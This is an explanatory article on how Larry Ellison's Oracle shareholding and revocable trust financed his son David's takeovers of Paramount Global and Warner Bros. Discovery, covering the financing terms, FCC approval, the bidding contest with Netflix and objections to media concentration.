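# How Larry Ellison's Oracle fortune backed the purchases of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery while Oracle's credit rating fell

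## Larry Ellison's fortune and the purchase of Paramount

The American businessman Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells database software and rents out computing power. Nearly all of his wealth is in Oracle shares. Between 2024 and 2026 he used that wealth to back two takeovers by his son David, a film producer. The takeover of Paramount Global, owner of the Paramount Pictures studio and the CBS television network, closed on 7 August 2025. The takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD), owner of the Warner Bros. studio, HBO and the news channel CNN, closed on 6 October 2026. The combined company took the name Skydance, according to ABC News' *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant* (2026). David Ellison runs it with a co-chief executive, Ynon Kreiz.

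In July 2026, while the purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD) was still pending, the rating agency Standard and Poor's cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk, because of Oracle's spending on data centres for AI. Oracle bought neither media company and does not owe their debts. Larry Ellison could promise tens of billions of dollars to his son's deals because he owned a large part of Oracle, whose share price has since fallen far below its 2025 peak. The takeovers led to a dispute over whether WBD could rely on the family's money, and to a separate objection to one family owning so much of American news and entertainment.

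### How the fortune is built

Ellison was Oracle's chief executive from 1977 until September 2014 and is now its executive chairman and chief technology officer, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Robbins, 2026), a Paramount shareholder's lawsuit against the Ellisons and the company's other directors. He keeps his Oracle shares in the Lawrence J. Ellison Revocable Trust, which he created in 1988. Trustees hold a trust's property on terms set by its creator, and the creator of a revocable trust can change those terms or take the property back. Ellison and Paul Marinelli are both trustees. Marinelli has worked for Ellison for more than twenty years and is president of his private investment firm. For most purposes the trust's money is Ellison's, though his power to take it back would matter to WBD's board.

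Weinman (2025), in *Kushner, Ellison and Apollo back hostile Warner Bros. bid*, reported that Paramount said in December 2025 that the trust held 1.16 billion Oracle shares, then worth about $252 billion. Bloomberg's index of billionaires put Ellison's fortune at $277 billion at the time, so Oracle shares made up about nine-tenths of it. Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 2.88 billion shares outstanding in June 2026, which makes the trust's stake about 40% of the company.

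Ellison's fortune is concentrated in Oracle stock, so each $1 change in the share price raises or lowers it by $1.16 billion. On a single day in September 2025 his wealth rose by $89 billion, and he was briefly the richest person in the world. By July 2026 Robbins put the value of the trust's Oracle shares at roughly $160 billion.

A takeover needs cash, which a shareholder can raise by selling shares or borrowing against them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ellison’s Vow to Backstop Paramount Bid Would Reshape Wealth* (2025), Ellison has rarely sold Oracle stock and has instead relied on loans to pay for his investments and lifestyle. Such loans are usually secured by pledged shares, which the lender may sell if the borrower defaults. By September 2025, Ellison had pledged about a quarter of his Oracle shares.

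Tax is one reason for a founder to borrow instead of selling shares. The United States taxes the gain on a share only when the owner sells it. A founder's shares cost next to nothing, so almost the whole sale price counts as gain, and the top federal rate on shares held for more than a year is 23.8% (a 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income). To end up with $10 billion in cash, a founder would have to sell about $13.1 billion of shares and pay $3.1 billion in tax. Borrowing the $10 billion would incur no tax, because a loan is not income. At an interest rate of 5%, the loan would cost $500 million a year, so the interest would take a little over six years to equal the tax. If the shares rise by more than 5% a year in the meantime, the founder is better off for having kept them. If the founder dies still owning them, the heirs owe no income tax on the gain up to that point,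 although the estate may owe estate tax.

Borrowing against his Oracle shares instead of selling them also helps Ellison keep his influence over the company. Each share carries one vote, so selling would gradually reduce the voting power of his 40% stake. A borrower who pledges shares normally keeps the votes as long as he meets the terms of the loan.

Borrowing against Oracle shares is risky because the shares that secure the loans are also most of the wealth from which Ellison would repay them. A fall in Oracle's share price therefore reduces both the value of the collateral and his ability to repay. This dependence on Oracle shares also limits how much he can borrow. Bloomberg Law pointed out that his personal guarantee of more than $40 billion for the WBD bid could force him to reduce his Oracle holding after all.

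### The deal with the Redstones

David Ellison, now 43, tried acting before he turned to producing. He founded his film company, Skydance Media, in a hangar at Santa Monica airport in 2010, according to Fortune (2024). Banks were pulling out of film finance after the 2008 crisis, and Paramount Pictures had lost a financing deal with Deutsche Bank. Ellison put together $350 million in financing in 2010 and became a regular partner of the studio. His father helped to finance the company, according to Robbins. Skydance's best-known film with Paramount is *Top Gun: Maverick*. RedBird Capital Partners, a private investment firm that former Goldman Sachs partner Gerry Cardinale founded in 2014, first invested in Skydance in 2019 and became the family's partner in the deals that followed.

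Skydance Media could take over the much larger Paramount Global because only Paramount's Class A shares carried votes. National Amusements, the Redstone family's cinema chain, owned 77.4% of the Class A shares but only 5.1% of the non-voting Class B shares, or about 9.5% of the company in total. Whoever bought National Amusements would control Paramount Global and have more leverage in settling terms with the remaining shareholders.

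The parties signed on 7 July 2024. Paramount (2024) set out the terms, under which the Ellisons and RedBird would bring in cash for three purposes:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying National Amusements from the Redstones | $2.4 billion |
| Buying out other shareholders who preferred cash | up to $4.5 billion |
| New capital for the company itself | $1.5 billion |

The total is $8.4 billion, usually reported as "$8 billion". The other Class A holders could exchange each share for $23 in cash or a little over one and a half Class B shares in the new company. Class B holders could take $15 a share in cash or keep their shares, but total cash for Class B was limited to $4.3 billion. Skydance Media then merged into the group in an all-stock deal. Its owners received 317 million new Class B shares, which valued their company at about $4.75 billion at $15 a share.

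The other shareholders had no vote on the deal because National Amusements held enough votes to approve it by written consent. A committee of independent directors negotiated the terms and had 45 days after the signing to look for a better offer. The price National Amusements received became a grievance. It owned about 63.5 million Paramount Global shares of both classes, so $2.4 billion comes to about $38 a share, against the $23 and $15 offered to everyone else. That comparison overstates the premium, because the $2.4 billion also covered a chain of 759 cinema screens. Still, funds run by the investment firm Gabelli, the largest Class A holders after the Redstones, thought the gap worth investigating. Ropes & Gray (2025), the law firm that advised National Amusements, gives the same $2.4 billion for the completed sale.

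Paramount announced the money from the Ellisons and RedBird as a joint commitment and did not publish how much each put in, but later ownership figures allow an estimate. The Ellisons took 77.5% of National Amusements and RedBird took 22.5%. The two also received 200 million warrants, which are rights to buy further shares at a set price. Paramount Skydance's *Form 10-K/A* for 2025 shows that these were split in the same ratio, 155 million to 45 million. If the cash was split the same way, the family provided about $6.5 billion and RedBird about $1.9 billion. However, in February 2026 the family companies that had bought into National Amusements held 221 million Class B shares directly and RedBird's equivalent fund held 84 million, a ratio of 73 to 27, so the family may have contributed somewhat less than $6.5 billion.

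Most of the family's part probably came from Larry Ellison. IBC, a trade publication for broadcasters, reported that the buyers' first application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, listed him as the owner of the whole 77.5%, through a trust and several companies. David Ellison would run the business.

### Who owns the company and who controls it

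That first application would have made Larry Ellison the controlling shareholder of CBS. The buyers changed it twice. In October 2024 they told the FCC that David would hold all of the family's votes. On 16 July 2025, eight days before the decision, they returned some of those votes to his father. The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the order that approved the deal, puts David's share of the family's votes at 64.5%. A company called Sayonara, which Larry Ellison controls through a revocable trust, has the other 35.5% and no veto. The family holds 77.5% of National Amusements, the cinema company, so David has almost exactly half of its votes, his father has 27.5% and RedBird has the other 22.5%. David is also the sole manager of the family companies that hold the stake.

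These votes matter because National Amusements, since renamed Harbor Lights Entertainment, owns every Class A share in the merged company, Paramount Skydance (hereafter Paramount). Class B shareholders cannot vote for directors. Paramount's *Form 8-K* (2026) told them that no vote would be held at the July 2026 annual meeting because Harbor Lights intended to approve the directors in writing beforehand.

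The economic interest, or the claim on the company's profits and value, is spread more widely. In February 2026 Paramount had about 1.11 billion shares of both classes. Counting each partner's portion of Harbor Lights and leaving out the unused warrants, the Ellison family owned about 42% of them and RedBird about 11%. Other investors owned the remaining 48% or so and had no votes. Two other published figures measure different things. Paramount Skydance lists David Ellison with 48.63% of the Class B shares, which includes the family's warrants and all of the Class B shares in Harbor Lights. It also credits him with shares because he manages the companies that own them, which shows who controls the shares but not whose money paid for them. The 2024 announcement put the buyers' side at about 70%, but that counted everyone who would receive shares in exchange for Skydance Media and assumed that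 other shareholders would take all the cash on offer.

The Ellisons may nominate up to five of the board's ten directors, and RedBird may nominate two. David Ellison and Paul Marinelli, Larry Ellison's longtime adviser, belong to a special category of director. According to Robbins, each has one more vote than there are directors, which makes eleven on a board of ten. The other eight directors have one vote each. Together the two men cast 22 of 30 votes, so they can carry any ordinary decision if they agree. In spring 2026, only four of the ten directors counted as independent under Nasdaq rules, which allow this for a company with a controlling shareholder.

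This structure made the next takeover easier. Paramount agreed to fund part of its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery by selling new Class B shares, which carry no votes, so it could raise tens of billions of dollars from outside investors without the Ellisons giving up control.

### The regulator's approval

The sale of Paramount needed the FCC's consent because CBS owns local television stations, which hold broadcasting licences. The review began in September 2024. Film and television unions wanted the buyers to guarantee minimum levels of union-made programming and station jobs. The Gabelli funds asked the FCC to wait until the funds had looked into the price paid to the Redstones. The Center for American Rights, a public-interest law firm that had complained about CBS News's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, asked for commitments on ideological bias and on racial quotas in hiring.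 The FCC ruled that none of those who filed qualified as a formal party, and it found no material harm to the public interest.

Skydance Media's promises came closest to what the Center for American Rights had asked for. The FCC (2025) listed them when it announced its approval on 24 July 2025. Skydance committed in writing that programming would reflect a range of political viewpoints and that CBS's reporting would be fair and fact-based. The company would employ an ombudsman for at least two years to assess complaints of bias and report to its president. It would not set up any diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Skydance also restated its commitment to local news, and the FCC counted the $1.5 billion of new capital among the benefits. The announcement did not set a level of employment.

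Accounts differ on how firmly these promises bind the company. Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*, a statement from an advocacy group that opposed the deal, says the order imposes them as merger conditions. The FCC presented them as Skydance Media's own commitments, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, spoke of what they would achieve "if implemented". Bloomberg Law's *Paramount, Skydance Win Merger Approval, Set Aug. 7 Closing Date* (2025) describes them as concessions that the Trump administration extracted. Promises about the content of news programmes are unusual in the approval of a change of ownership.

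The FCC approved the merger by two votes to one, with the Republicans Carr and Olivia Trusty in favour and the Democrat Anna Gomez dissenting (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Approves Skydance–Paramount Merger Amid ‘Back-Door’ Deal Allegations*, 2025). Her objection centred on the lawsuit Donald Trump filed against CBS and Paramount Global in October 2024 over the Harris interview. Paramount Global settled it for $16 million in July 2025, weeks before the FCC's decision. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), Gomez called the suit baseless and accused the FCC of using its power to press the company into a private settlement. The majority treated the lawsuit as unrelated to its review.

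In reply to questions from Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Ron Wyden, Skydance Media said that it had not been a party to the settlement and that Paramount Global could settle such cases for up to $50 million without asking it. Skydance had agreed to one term, on publishing transcripts of interviews with presidential candidates, although it did not think its consent was necessary. The reply does not address Gomez's charge, which was against the FCC and Paramount Global, so both accounts could be true.

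Paramount (2025) announced that the deal closed on 7 August, two weeks after the vote, with David Ellison as chairman and chief executive. The Class B shares began trading on Nasdaq that day under the symbol PSKY.

### How to read the prices and ratings

News reports put the Paramount takeover at $8 billion, which is the cash the buyers brought. The companies valued the merged business at about $28 billion, but that figure is an enterprise value, which includes debt. The same sort of difference explains why four prices are in use for Warner Bros. Discovery.

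Equity value is what a buyer pays for a company's shares. Enterprise value is that sum plus the debt the buyer takes over. Someone who pays $200,000 for a house and also takes on its $100,000 mortgage has bought a $300,000 house: the first figure corresponds to equity value, and the last to enterprise value. (Analysts usually subtract the company's cash from its debt before adding it.)

| Reported price of WBD | What it measures |
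|---|---|
| $81 billion | Equity value at the final price of $31 a share |
| $108 billion | Enterprise value at Paramount's December 2025 bid of $30 a share |
| $110 billion or $111 billion | Enterprise value at the final price of $31 a share |

Dividing $81 billion by $31 a share gives about 2.6 billion WBD shares, so raising the bid by one dollar a share added about $2.6 billion, which accounts for the increase from $108 billion to almost $111 billion. The last two prices, "approximately $110 billion" in Robbins and "nearly $111 billion" in ABC News, are the same total rounded differently. That total includes about $30 billion of WBD's debt.

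In equity financing, investors pay cash for new shares, and the company never has to repay them. In debt financing, lenders provide cash that the company must repay with interest. Paramount's December 2025 bid combined the two. According to Weinman, investors were to supply $40.7 billion of equity, and Bank of America, Citigroup and the investment firm Apollo were to lend $54 billion. The total of $94.7 billion is less than the $108 billion enterprise value because Paramount did not need to pay off all of WBD's debt at once. The stock cost roughly $78 billion at $30 a share, and Paramount had set aside about $17 billion of the new loans to replace and extend an existing WBD loan. Most of WBD's remaining debt could remain outstanding.

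The word "equity" has two meanings in reports on the deal. WBD's shareholders received the $81 billion of equity value. Paramount's investors supplied about half as much in equity financing, which Larry Ellison guaranteed.

Lenders judge a borrower partly by its credit rating. Standard and Poor's ratings run from AAA, the highest, to D, for a borrower in default, and each step is called a notch. Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and ratings of BB+ and below are junk. Many insurers and bond funds limit how much junk debt they may own, so a company that falls to junk usually finds fewer lenders and pays more interest. In December 2025, Standard and Poor's rated Paramount BB+, which is junk, while Fitch, a rival agency that uses the same letters, rated it BBB-, which is investment grade. Standard and Poor's has rated Oracle BBB-, one notch above junk, since July 2026.

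## The bidding for Warner Bros. Discovery and the dispute over the Ellison money

David Ellison made his first offer for Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD) on 14 September 2025, a little over five weeks after he took charge of Paramount. WBD was then preparing to split into two companies. One would hold the Warner Bros. studio, HBO and the HBO Max streaming service, and the other, Discovery Global, would hold CNN and the rest of the cable channels. Paramount wanted to buy all of WBD before the split.

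Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) described the negotiations day by day in the proxy statement it sent shareholders before they voted on the final deal. Paramount had earlier given a different version of some events.

| Date | Bidder | Price per WBD share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Paramount | $19.00 | Cash and Paramount shares |
| 30 September | Paramount | $22.00 | Two-thirds cash, one-third shares |
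| 13 October | Paramount | $23.50 | 80% cash, 20% shares |
| 20 November | Paramount | $25.50 | 85% cash, 15% shares |
| 20 November | Netflix | $27.00 | 81% cash, 19% shares |
| 1 December | Paramount | $26.50 | All cash |
| 1 December | Netflix | $27.75 | $22.50 in cash, $5.25 in shares |
| 4 December | Paramount | $30.00 | All cash |
| 4 December | Netflix (signed) | $27.75 | $23.25 in cash, $4.50 in shares |
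| 19 January 2026 | Netflix (revised) | $27.75 | All cash |
| 21 February | Paramount (signed 27 February) | $31.00 | All cash, plus a fee for delay |

Netflix's prices were for the studio and streaming business alone. WBD's shareholders would have kept Discovery Global as a separate company.

### From the first offer to the Netflix agreement

WBD's shares had traded at $12.54 before the press reported Paramount's interest, and Paramount's first offer was about 50% above that price. WBD's board still thought the offer was too low. It also disliked that part of the payment would be in Paramount's non-voting shares, and it noted that Paramount had given no details of the equity financing.

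Larry Ellison joined the talks early. He spoke by video with David Zaslav, WBD's chief executive, on 24 September and 9 October, and he and his son met Zaslav in person on 24 November. Zaslav told his board in September that the Ellisons had indicated he would receive a pay package worth several hundred million dollars if the companies merged. He said he had told them it would be inappropriate to discuss that yet.

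WBD rejected Paramount's first three offers and opened an auction on 21 October. Over the next six weeks, Paramount changed its account of who would supply the equity. On 12 November its chief strategy officer, Andy Gordon, told WBD's bankers that the Ellison family would backstop all of it, meaning the family would pay whatever other investors did not. In its 20 November bid, Paramount promised that the family and RedBird would fund the full $34.5 billion, but it attached no equity commitment documents. WBD's advisers asked for details two days later.

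On 1 December Paramount offered a weaker funding commitment. Seven American and foreign investors would together put up $37.2 billion, but each would have to pay only if all the others did. Zaslav told David Ellison on 3 December that the Ellison family and RedBird should backstop the whole sum.

Paramount's reply reached WBD the next day, a few hours before a board meeting. Paramount now offered $30 a share, and the Ellison trust would backstop $40.4 billion. Netflix had warned that it would withdraw unless WBD signed before the stock market opened the next morning. At about five o'clock, while the directors were still meeting, David Ellison texted Zaslav that $30 was not Paramount's "best and final" offer. Zaslav did not answer, and WBD signed with Netflix that evening.

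The Netflix agreement valued the studio and streaming business at $82.7 billion including debt, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Paramount Skydance’s $110 Billion Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026). The agreement restricted WBD's contact with rival bidders, and WBD would owe Netflix $2.8 billion if it left the deal for a better offer. On 8 December Paramount therefore took its offer of $30 a share directly to WBD's shareholders through a tender offer, which asks shareholders to sell at a stated price by a deadline. Such an offer is hostile when the target's board opposes it.

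Under the Netflix deal, shareholders would also have kept Discovery Global, so Paramount's $30 offer was higher only if Discovery Global was worth less than $2.25 per WBD share. Paramount valued it at $1, while analysts put it between $3 and $5, according to TheWrap's *Larry Ellison Makes ‘Irrevocable Personal Guarantee’ of $40.4 Billion Towards Paramount’s WBD*. By the analysts' estimates, the Netflix deal was worth $30.75 to $32.75 a share.

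### Why the board distrusted the trust

WBD's board told shareholders on 17 December to reject the tender offer. Its most serious objection concerned the trust, because Larry Ellison could take back the property in it at any time. If he moved the Oracle shares into his own name before closing, WBD would be left with a contract against a trust that had little to pay with, and no member of the family had personally committed to pay. The board wrote that a revocable trust "is no replacement for a secured commitment by a controlling stockholder", according to Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery board rejects Paramount's hostile bid* (2025). The board added that the trust's documents contained "gaps, loopholes and limitations".

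Under American law, a creditor can ask a court to recover property that a debtor has moved to escape a debt. But WBD would have had to bring that case after its sale had collapsed, when its shares would probably have been worth far less. Its board was choosing between two buyers and had good reason to avoid the risk.

The trust's offer also capped the damages it could owe, even if it broke the agreement deliberately. If the cap was low enough, breaking the agreement could cost the trust less than completing the purchase. Suppose WBD lost $20 billion of its value between signing and closing, and the cap was $5 billion (both figures are invented). The trust would save $15 billion by breaking the agreement and paying the damages, unless a court ordered it to complete the purchase.

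According to TheWrap, the board also complained that the trust's assets and liabilities were undisclosed and could change. Ellison had pledged a quarter of his Oracle shares to lenders, who would have first claim on them.

The board accused Paramount of having "consistently misled" shareholders by telling them that the family fully backed the equity. The charge has some basis, since Paramount had promised the family's full backing in November and then proposed seven investors who could all withdraw if one did. By the time of the tender offer, however, the trust had committed to $40.4 billion of the $40.7 billion in equity. The two sides still disagreed about whether a promise from the trust amounted to a promise from the family.

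Two Fortune articles differ on why the board called the offer "illusory". On the day of the rejection, Fortune (2025) connected the word with the terms of the tender offer. Paramount had kept the right to change the price or withdraw "at any time", and the offer would expire long before regulators could finish their reviews. On 22 December, Fortune (2025) applied the word to the funding and the revocable trust. The first explanation fits the board's quoted reasoning better, but the complaint about the terms is weaker than the one about the trust, because bidders commonly attach conditions to a tender offer and extend it while regulators work.

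Another objection was that Paramount itself was a much weaker borrower than Netflix. Its shares were worth about $15 billion in total, its credit rating was junk or one notch above, depending on the agency, and it proposed to borrow $54 billion.

### Paramount's defence

Paramount answered on 22 December in an announcement that AllYourScreens reproduced. The trust had existed for nearly 40 years and had been a party to many transactions, so it was unlikely to be used to cheat a counterparty. It held most of Larry Ellison's assets, including Oracle shares then worth about $252 billion. The $40.4 billion commitment was about 16% of that. Even without the shares already pledged to lenders, the stake was worth roughly $189 billion, more than four times the commitment.

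Paramount could also argue that its offer was simpler, because it would pay $30 a share in cash for the whole company. Netflix was offering $27.75 a share, partly in its own stock, for the studio and streaming business, and WBD's shareholders would keep the declining cable business. Netflix could also pay less if the business it was buying carried more debt than agreed, and WBD had not published how that reduction would be calculated. WBD's board had said Paramount's offer was worth less once adjusted for risk, but had not given the size of the adjustment.

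Paramount said that in the twelve weeks before WBD signed with Netflix, WBD never raised its concerns about the trust or asked for a personal guarantee. WBD's account contradicts the first claim. It says that Zaslav and WBD's lawyers both told Paramount on 3 December that they wanted a full backstop from the family and RedBird. But WBD does not record asking for Larry Ellison's personal guarantee, so Paramount may be right about that. The timing explains much of the disagreement. Paramount first offered the trust's backstop on 4 December, hours before WBD signed with Netflix and stopped talking to other bidders, so WBD had almost no time to object and Paramount could not respond.

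On 10 December, Paramount told WBD's shareholders that the trust would "happily address" concerns about the equity in the contract. By 19 December, shareholders had tendered only 397,252 shares, about one in every 6,300. Shareholders usually wait until close to the deadline, so the low count is weak evidence of their views. Still, Paramount chose to meet the board's objections and left its price at $30 a share.

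### The guarantee of 22 December 2025

Larry Ellison irrevocably promised to pay $40.4 billion of the equity himself if necessary. This answered the main objection, because WBD would now have a claim against Ellison as well as the trust. Neither could any longer avoid payment by moving the Oracle shares to the other. The guarantee also protected WBD if other investors withdrew, as Jared Kushner's Affinity Partners already had. According to TheWrap, the family planned to invest only $11.8 billion, less than a third of what Ellison guaranteed, while funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi were to provide $24 billion.

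The guarantee did not cover the $54 billion of loans. Paramount also announced no collateral for the guarantee, although WBD's board had asked for a "secured" commitment. WBD was relying on Ellison's general wealth, which depended on Oracle's share price.

Ellison's guarantee also covered any damages claims against Paramount. If Paramount broke the agreement, WBD might win an award larger than a company worth $15 billion could pay, and Ellison would now be liable for it. Paramount's announcement did not say whether this liability was limited, but the final agreement two months later expressly ruled out a limit.

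He also agreed not to revoke the trust or "adversely transfer" its assets while the deal was pending. If he kept that promise, WBD would not have to sue to recover assets moved out of the trust before closing. The word "adversely" allowed some transfers, and the two sides could have disagreed about which ones. The promise could not protect WBD against a fall in the value of the trust's assets, and Oracle's shares fell steeply in the following months.

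Paramount responded to the complaint about secrecy by publishing records of the trust's 1.16 billion Oracle shares and saying that all of the trust's material liabilities were public. Shareholders could then compare the promise with the wealth behind it. However, the disclosure covered the trust's finances on only one date, and Ellison could still borrow more against the shares unless that counted as an adverse transfer.

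Finally, Paramount offered to pay WBD $5.8 billion if regulators blocked the deal, up from $5 billion. Netflix had offered the same fee, as Grantham-Philips (2025) noted in *Not only did Larry Ellison personally guarantee $40.4 billion for his son’s*. But Paramount's fee was worth less to WBD because leaving Netflix would cost WBD about $4.3 billion, made up of $2.8 billion owed to Netflix and about $1.5 billion to holders of WBD's own bonds. WBD would owe the bondholders that money if it failed to exchange their bonds for better-protected ones by the end of 2026, and Paramount wanted the power to stop the exchange. If regulators then blocked Paramount's deal, WBD would have about $1.5 billion of the fee left after those costs.

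Investors took the guarantee as a sign that the contest would continue. WBD's shares rose 3.9% before the market opened, according to Bloomberg's *WBD Up on Ellison’s $40.4b Guarantee for Paramount’s Offer* (2025). The same day, Netflix refinanced part of its planned $59 billion of debt to protect its investment-grade rating, according to Bloomberg's *Larry Ellison Pledges $40 Billion to Boost Warner Bros. Bid* (2025).

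### How Paramount won in February

WBD's directors acknowledged that the guarantee was an improvement, but on 7 January 2026 they again urged shareholders to reject the offer. They now emphasized Paramount's borrowing. Mediaite's *Warner Bros. Discovery Board Shuts Down Paramount’s Revised Hostile Takeover Push* quoted their warning about "an extraordinary amount of incremental debt" and their view that the offer carried materially more risk than the Netflix deal.

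Paramount sued WBD and its directors in Delaware on 12 January, alleging that they had withheld information from shareholders. The court refused to speed up the case. A week later Netflix changed its $27.75 offer to all cash, which removed one of Paramount's advantages and allowed an earlier shareholder vote. Paramount (2026) then asked WBD's shareholders to vote against the Netflix merger at a meeting planned for 20 March.

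On 10 February Paramount kept its price at $30 a share but offered to cover most of the costs of switching buyers. It would pay the $2.8 billion fee WBD would owe Netflix and reimburse WBD for the possible $1.5 billion payment to bondholders. It would also give WBD more freedom to refinance a large loan, and pay shareholders an extra sum for each day the deal remained open after the end of 2026. The next day, a representative of one of Paramount's financial advisers told a WBD director that Paramount would add $1 a share if the board agreed to talk.

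WBD needed Netflix's permission for those talks, and on 17 February Netflix gave it for six days. WBD used the time to press Ellison and the trust to replace, with their own money, any part of the bank loans that was unavailable at closing for any reason. Paramount agreed only that Ellison and the trust would add equity if the lenders refused to pay because Paramount could not show that it was solvent.

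During the talks, a Singapore organisation called Nobelis Capital also offered to buy WBD, for $32.50 a share. It claimed to have deposited $7.5 billion at J.P. Morgan, but WBD's advisers could not find the deposit, and a banker named in the proposal said he had never heard of Nobelis. WBD ignored the offer.

Paramount's proposal of 21 February raised the price to $31 a share, started the fee for delay three months earlier and increased the fee for a regulatory failure to $7 billion. Because Paramount would also cover the costs of leaving Netflix, WBD could now expect to keep the full $7 billion if regulators stopped the deal. Paramount also largely accepted that it could not withdraw solely because the cable channels declined. WBD's board judged the final version superior on 26 February, and Netflix declined to match it the same day. Paramount paid Netflix the $2.8 billion termination fee,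 then signed with WBD on 27 February.

The extra dollar alone does not explain why the board changed its mind, because at $31 Paramount's offer was higher than Netflix's only if Discovery Global was worth less than $3.25 a share, and the analysts' December estimates ranged from $3 to $5. Warner Bros. Discovery also cited reasons including the certainty of cash for the whole company, the larger regulatory fee and the strength of the Ellisons' commitments. The directors still listed Paramount's negative free cash flow (cash from operations less spending on long-lived assets) and its debt among the risks. By then Fitch had joined Standard and Poor's in rating Paramount junk.

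### What Ellison and the trust finally promised

The guaranteed part of the price rose from $40.4 billion in December to $45.72 billion in the February agreement. Ellison and the trust signed a separate guarantee in WBD's favour, which covered much more than that sum:

| Obligation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Part of the price owed to WBD's shareholders | $45.72 billion |
| Extra equity if Paramount could not otherwise show solvency | No limit |
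| Fee to Netflix for ending its agreement | $2.8 billion |
| Payment to WBD's bondholders, if due | About $1.5 billion |
| Fee if competition or foreign regulators blocked the deal | $7 billion |
| Damages for breach of contract or fraud | No limit |

These amounts cannot simply be added together. For example, Paramount would owe the purchase price only if the deal closed, and the $7 billion fee only if regulators stopped it.

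WBD could demand the full amount from either Ellison or the trust. Both agreed not to revoke the trust, change its terms in a way that weakened its ability to pay, or take other steps to avoid payment. WBD could ask a court to make them pay instead of settling for damages, even if Paramount failed to issue the shares the trust was due for its money. These terms addressed the December objections to the cap on damages and the revocable trust. The guarantee required companies that Ellison controlled to help win regulatory approval, but exempted Oracle.

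The trust separately agreed to buy $46.72 billion of new Paramount shares, and RedBird agreed to buy $250 million. The trust's commitment differs from the $45.72 billion it guaranteed because the two contracts covered different things. Its investment included the $2.8 billion for Netflix, which left $43.92 billion to pay at closing. More equity was needed after December because the higher price added about $2.6 billion and the Netflix payment added $2.8 billion, while the main loan stayed at $54 billion. The trust could pass part of its investment to others, subject to limits on foreign ownership, but it remained responsible for the full amount if they did not pay. The amount the family paid at closing therefore depended on how many other investors joined.

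The promise about solvency was the most unusual part of the agreement. Before lenders pay out a large takeover loan, they usually require a senior officer of the borrower to certify that the company will be solvent once it has taken on the debt. Solvency generally means that a company's assets are worth more than its debts and that it can pay those debts as they fall due. If business worsened between signing and closing, the officer might be unable to certify solvency, and the lenders could withhold the $54 billion. More equity would solve the problem by reducing how much Paramount had to borrow.

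WBD expected the combined company to owe about $82 billion. If its assets had been worth a hypothetical $79 billion, Ellison and the trust would have had to put in at least $3 billion more, though a real test would also consider cash flow. The agreement set no upper limit on this extra equity. WBD's board called the commitment unprecedented for a public takeover of that size.

It did not cover every way the loans could fail. If a lender refused to pay, Ellison did not have to replace the money, although WBD had originally asked that he do so. But the merger agreement did not let Paramount withdraw because it lacked financing, so Paramount would have breached the agreement if it failed to pay, and Ellison had guaranteed the damages without limit. WBD was well protected either way, but if a lender refused to pay, WBD might have had to sue for its money.

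The lenders committed the $54 billion in loans for only 364 days after closing, along with a $3.5 billion credit line. The interest margin would rise by 0.25 percentage points every three months, which gave Paramount a strong reason to replace the loans with longer-term debt. The lenders also limited leverage, or debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, to 5.5 at the end of each quarter. WBD put the combined company's leverage at about 7 before any savings from the merger. Lenders often let a borrower count expected savings as earnings, which could explain some of the difference.

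### The price at closing

The delay fee was $0.00277778 a share for each day after 30 September 2026, up to and including the day of closing. That is 25 cents a share every 90 days, or about $650 million a quarter on roughly 2.6 billion shares. The deal closed on 6 October, so six days of fees added $0.01666668 to the $31 price, for a total of $31.01666668 a share.

The delay cost about $43 million, and the trust had promised to buy more Paramount shares to cover any such fee. Shareholders would have received nothing extra under the version Paramount proposed on 10 February, in which the fee started after 31 December.

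Larry Ellison's guarantee ended, under its terms, once the deal closed and Paramount had paid everything it owed under the merger agreement. Only WBD could enforce the guarantee, so it gave the lenders no claim on him for the debt the combined company now carries.

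## The objection to one family owning so much news and entertainment

Critics objected to the Ellisons' purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery whether or not the family could pay for it. David Ellison's company now owns CBS News and CNN, the Paramount and Warner Bros. film studios, and the streaming services Paramount+ and HBO Max. It also owns 15 local CBS stations and more than 50 cable channels, including Nickelodeon, Comedy Central, TNT and the Food Network. His father, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump, whose appointees approved the deal in Washington.

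Neera Tanden, president of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said in July 2026 that the merger would limit Americans' choices, probably raise prices, and damage democracy by giving a Trump ally control of CBS and CNN. She also called the federal approval corrupt.

Her statement made three claims that need different evidence. Whether competition suffers depends on market shares and on how cinemas and cable companies bargain with the studios. Whether CBS News and CNN lose editorial independence depends on how the owners treat the newsrooms, and an owner with only one news channel could interfere just as easily. Whether regulators did the Ellisons a favour depends on how officials reached their decisions, not on whether the merger is harmful, because officials could approve a harmless merger as a favour or a harmful one by mistake.

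American merger law is mainly about competition. In April, the Center for American Progress (2026) published a letter that tried to apply that law to the newsrooms by arguing that common ownership of CBS News and CNN would weaken competition in the news market. The states that later sued did not make that claim in court.

### The case for a larger company

Paramount mainly argued that the older media companies are too small to compete with Netflix, Amazon and other technology firms. In a letter quoted by the television blog NickALive (2026), its chief legal officer, Makan Delrahim, wrote that Paramount had 5.8% of American viewing on subscription streaming services and WBD had 5.0%, compared with 32.5% for Netflix, 16.7% for Disney and 15.3% for Amazon. The merged company would therefore still be smaller in streaming than any of the three. Delrahim wrote that neither Paramount nor WBD could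 grow to the size of the leaders without "something transformative".

Both companies depended on cable channels that were losing viewers to streaming. In one month of 2026, streaming services took 48% of American viewing and cable channels 22%, according to Fox Business' *California AG blasts Paramount-WBD merger as ‘illegal’*. Paramount said a lawsuit against the merger would in practice "shield those dominant streaming platforms".

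David Ellison also made promises about output and jobs. In March 2026 the two companies publicly committed to release at least 30 films a year, and Ellison later agreed to spend more on production in the United States. When the deal closed, he said the aim had been to "create a stronger competitor" (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*).

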